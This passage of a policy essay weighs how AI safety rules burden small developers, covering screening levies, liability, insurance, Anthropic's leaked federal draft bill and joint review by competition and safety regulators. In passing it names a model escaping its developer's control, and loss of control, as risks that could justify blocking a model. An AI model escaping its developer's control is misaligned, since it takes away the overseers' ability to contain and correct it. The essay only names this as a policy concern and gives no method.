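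Duties based on capability avoid this problem, but they require finding out what a model can do, and a full evaluation is expensive. Publicly funded screening would help. Suppose 30 developers take a basic test at $200,000 each, and the three with worrying results then have a full evaluation at $2 million each. The total is $12 million, compared with $60 million for fully evaluating all 30. A levy of about 0.008 percent of annualized revenue on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cover it. Small developers would take the test for free, but it would be mandatory, and a bad result would bring the same duties that large companies face.

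Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. The EU's new strict-liability rules, which cover software, start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Liability spares a harmless start-up almost all the cost of regulation. But it does little to deter a small firm with a dangerous model, because a firm with $50 million in assets could pay for only a twentieth of $1 billion in damage.

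Compulsory insurance would close that gap. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident is 1 percent, the premium must be at least $10 million, the same burden as in the first example. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the premium could be near $100,000. Premiums would depend on how dangerous a firm's work is rather than on the firm's size, which is what a legislature should want. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate the chance from, and they may refuse to cover new developers because they know little about them.

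Shared tools and public computing lower firms' costs without weakening any safety duty. California's SB 53 plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support AI research and safety testing. Frazier wants governments to support joint research on problems such as reliable training and alignment, on the model of Sematech, the American chipmakers' research consortium. He accepts that more laboratories may make a loss of control or the theft of a model more likely. Shared tools reduce that risk only at firms that choose to use them.

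The best combination is compulsory screening, paid for by the public or a levy, followed by duties that depend on the result. Rules can still use revenue to determine who pays and how often a developer must file routine reports, but models should be checked for the ability to help make a biological weapon regardless of the developer's revenue.

### Whether large developers write rules to shut out rivals

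Large developers have proposed rules for their own industry. OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's first element as a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Anthropic published a framework the same month. Critics suspect that such companies can easily afford to comply with the rules they ask for, and that they expect their rivals to struggle.

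The companies reply that they are mostly binding themselves. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for transparency rules excluded start-ups and small developers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic also cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies as one reason it endorsed the law.

The history of SB 53 partly supports the companies. In July 2025 a committee of the California Assembly (2025) added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes widened the exemption for small developers and spared the largest ones the audits. That outcome would suit leading companies that wanted light rules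 for themselves, but not ones that wanted to burden their rivals.

A company gives up little when it asks for a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and its own policy has required one every three to six months since February. A rival that crossed the threshold would have to build that process from scratch. Still, a rival with $500 million in revenue could pay $10 million, or 2 percent of that revenue, without much danger of failing.

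### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Both sides objected to the draft, which makes it a good test of the charge.

Sacks objected that the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller companies. According to EconoTimes, he had also argued that focused models put pressure on closed-model companies through lower prices and faster answers. But in the framework on which its staff based the draft, Anthropic (2026) proposed a second condition, that a developer also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Congress kept both conditions, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt however much computing power it used. The spending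 test would also cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which can escape SB 53's heavier duties. Sacks would have a stronger case if a later Congress dropped the second condition, or if customers began to demand the same reports from exempt firms.

Open-weight developers have a better objection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* mentions social media users who asked whether Anthropic's strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage, and under the framework it could. An evaluator would take active safeguards into account when judging a model's risk, which favours closed models because users can strip the safeguards from an open one. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict a model already in use, which an open-weight developer cannot do. This difference in treatment would suit a company that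 sells closed models, but it isn't proof of bad faith, because it follows from a real difference in risk. Under a fair rule, evaluators would judge an open model before release, by how much risk it adds to what people can already download.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was far too weak. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, as New York's garages did.

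The draft would also make it hard to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim adds that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

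Anthropic also wanted to override some state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries disagree on key definitions. A small company has few lawyers to sort out these differences, so a single national rule can help new firms. But in its own framework, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the toughest measures the framework proposed. The framework had suggested evaluator standards, licensing and random assignment to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. By the framework's test, the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

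Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic accepted some of the criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the wording on state law, and that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this response in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, arguing that officials must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than he intended.

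Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, since a law can cost every developer money without restraining any of them. But the draft doesn't fit the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. A company with that aim would ask for expensive, licensed audits and a low revenue threshold, and Anthropic asked for cheap audits and a high threshold. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect the company from the government, which had forced it to withdraw two models four months earlier. Weak rules for the leading developers also serve those developers' interests, and a legislature that looks only for barriers to entry will miss them.

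### Letting each regulator comment on the other's plans

Someone other than the leading developers should check how a safety rule affects new firms trying to enter the market, and competition remedies should be checked for danger by someone who is not a competition lawyer. Regulators already do something similar in other fields. Before an American banking agency approves a bank merger, it must normally ask the Attorney General for a report on competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can advise the financial regulators that a rule harms competition, and those regulators must publish a reply. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that a competition authority must consult the privacy regulators when it examines a company's compliance with privacy law. Britain's competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators also meet in the Digital Regulation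 Cooperation Forum, which would be a natural place to involve the AI Security Institute.

A government could combine these for AI:

1. The safety agency sends the competition authority each draft rule, with estimates of the yearly cost, the waiting time and the evaluator hours for the smallest firm it covers.
2. The authority has 30 days to publish its comments. If it objects, it must propose a cheaper way to get the same protection.
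3. The competition authority sends the safety agency each proposed remedy that would transfer models, staff, data or access to a phone's functions.
4. The agency has 30 days to say who could misuse the access and whether officials could take it back. It puts details that would help an attacker in a confidential annex.
5. Whichever body makes the final decision publishes its reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice.

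Neither the competition authority nor the safety agency should have a veto, because a veto would let competition officials block a safety test or let safety officials protect a monopoly. In an emergency, the safety agency should act at once and receive comments afterwards, but it should be required to reconsider the rule within 60 days.

Such a review could catch small faults as well as large ones. For example, Anthropic's framework would create a channel for reporting attempts to copy models, but only the agency and other developers above the threshold would receive the reports. A small laboratory exempt from the duties would therefore miss the warnings. A competition official could suggest opening the channel to any developer that can keep the reports secure.
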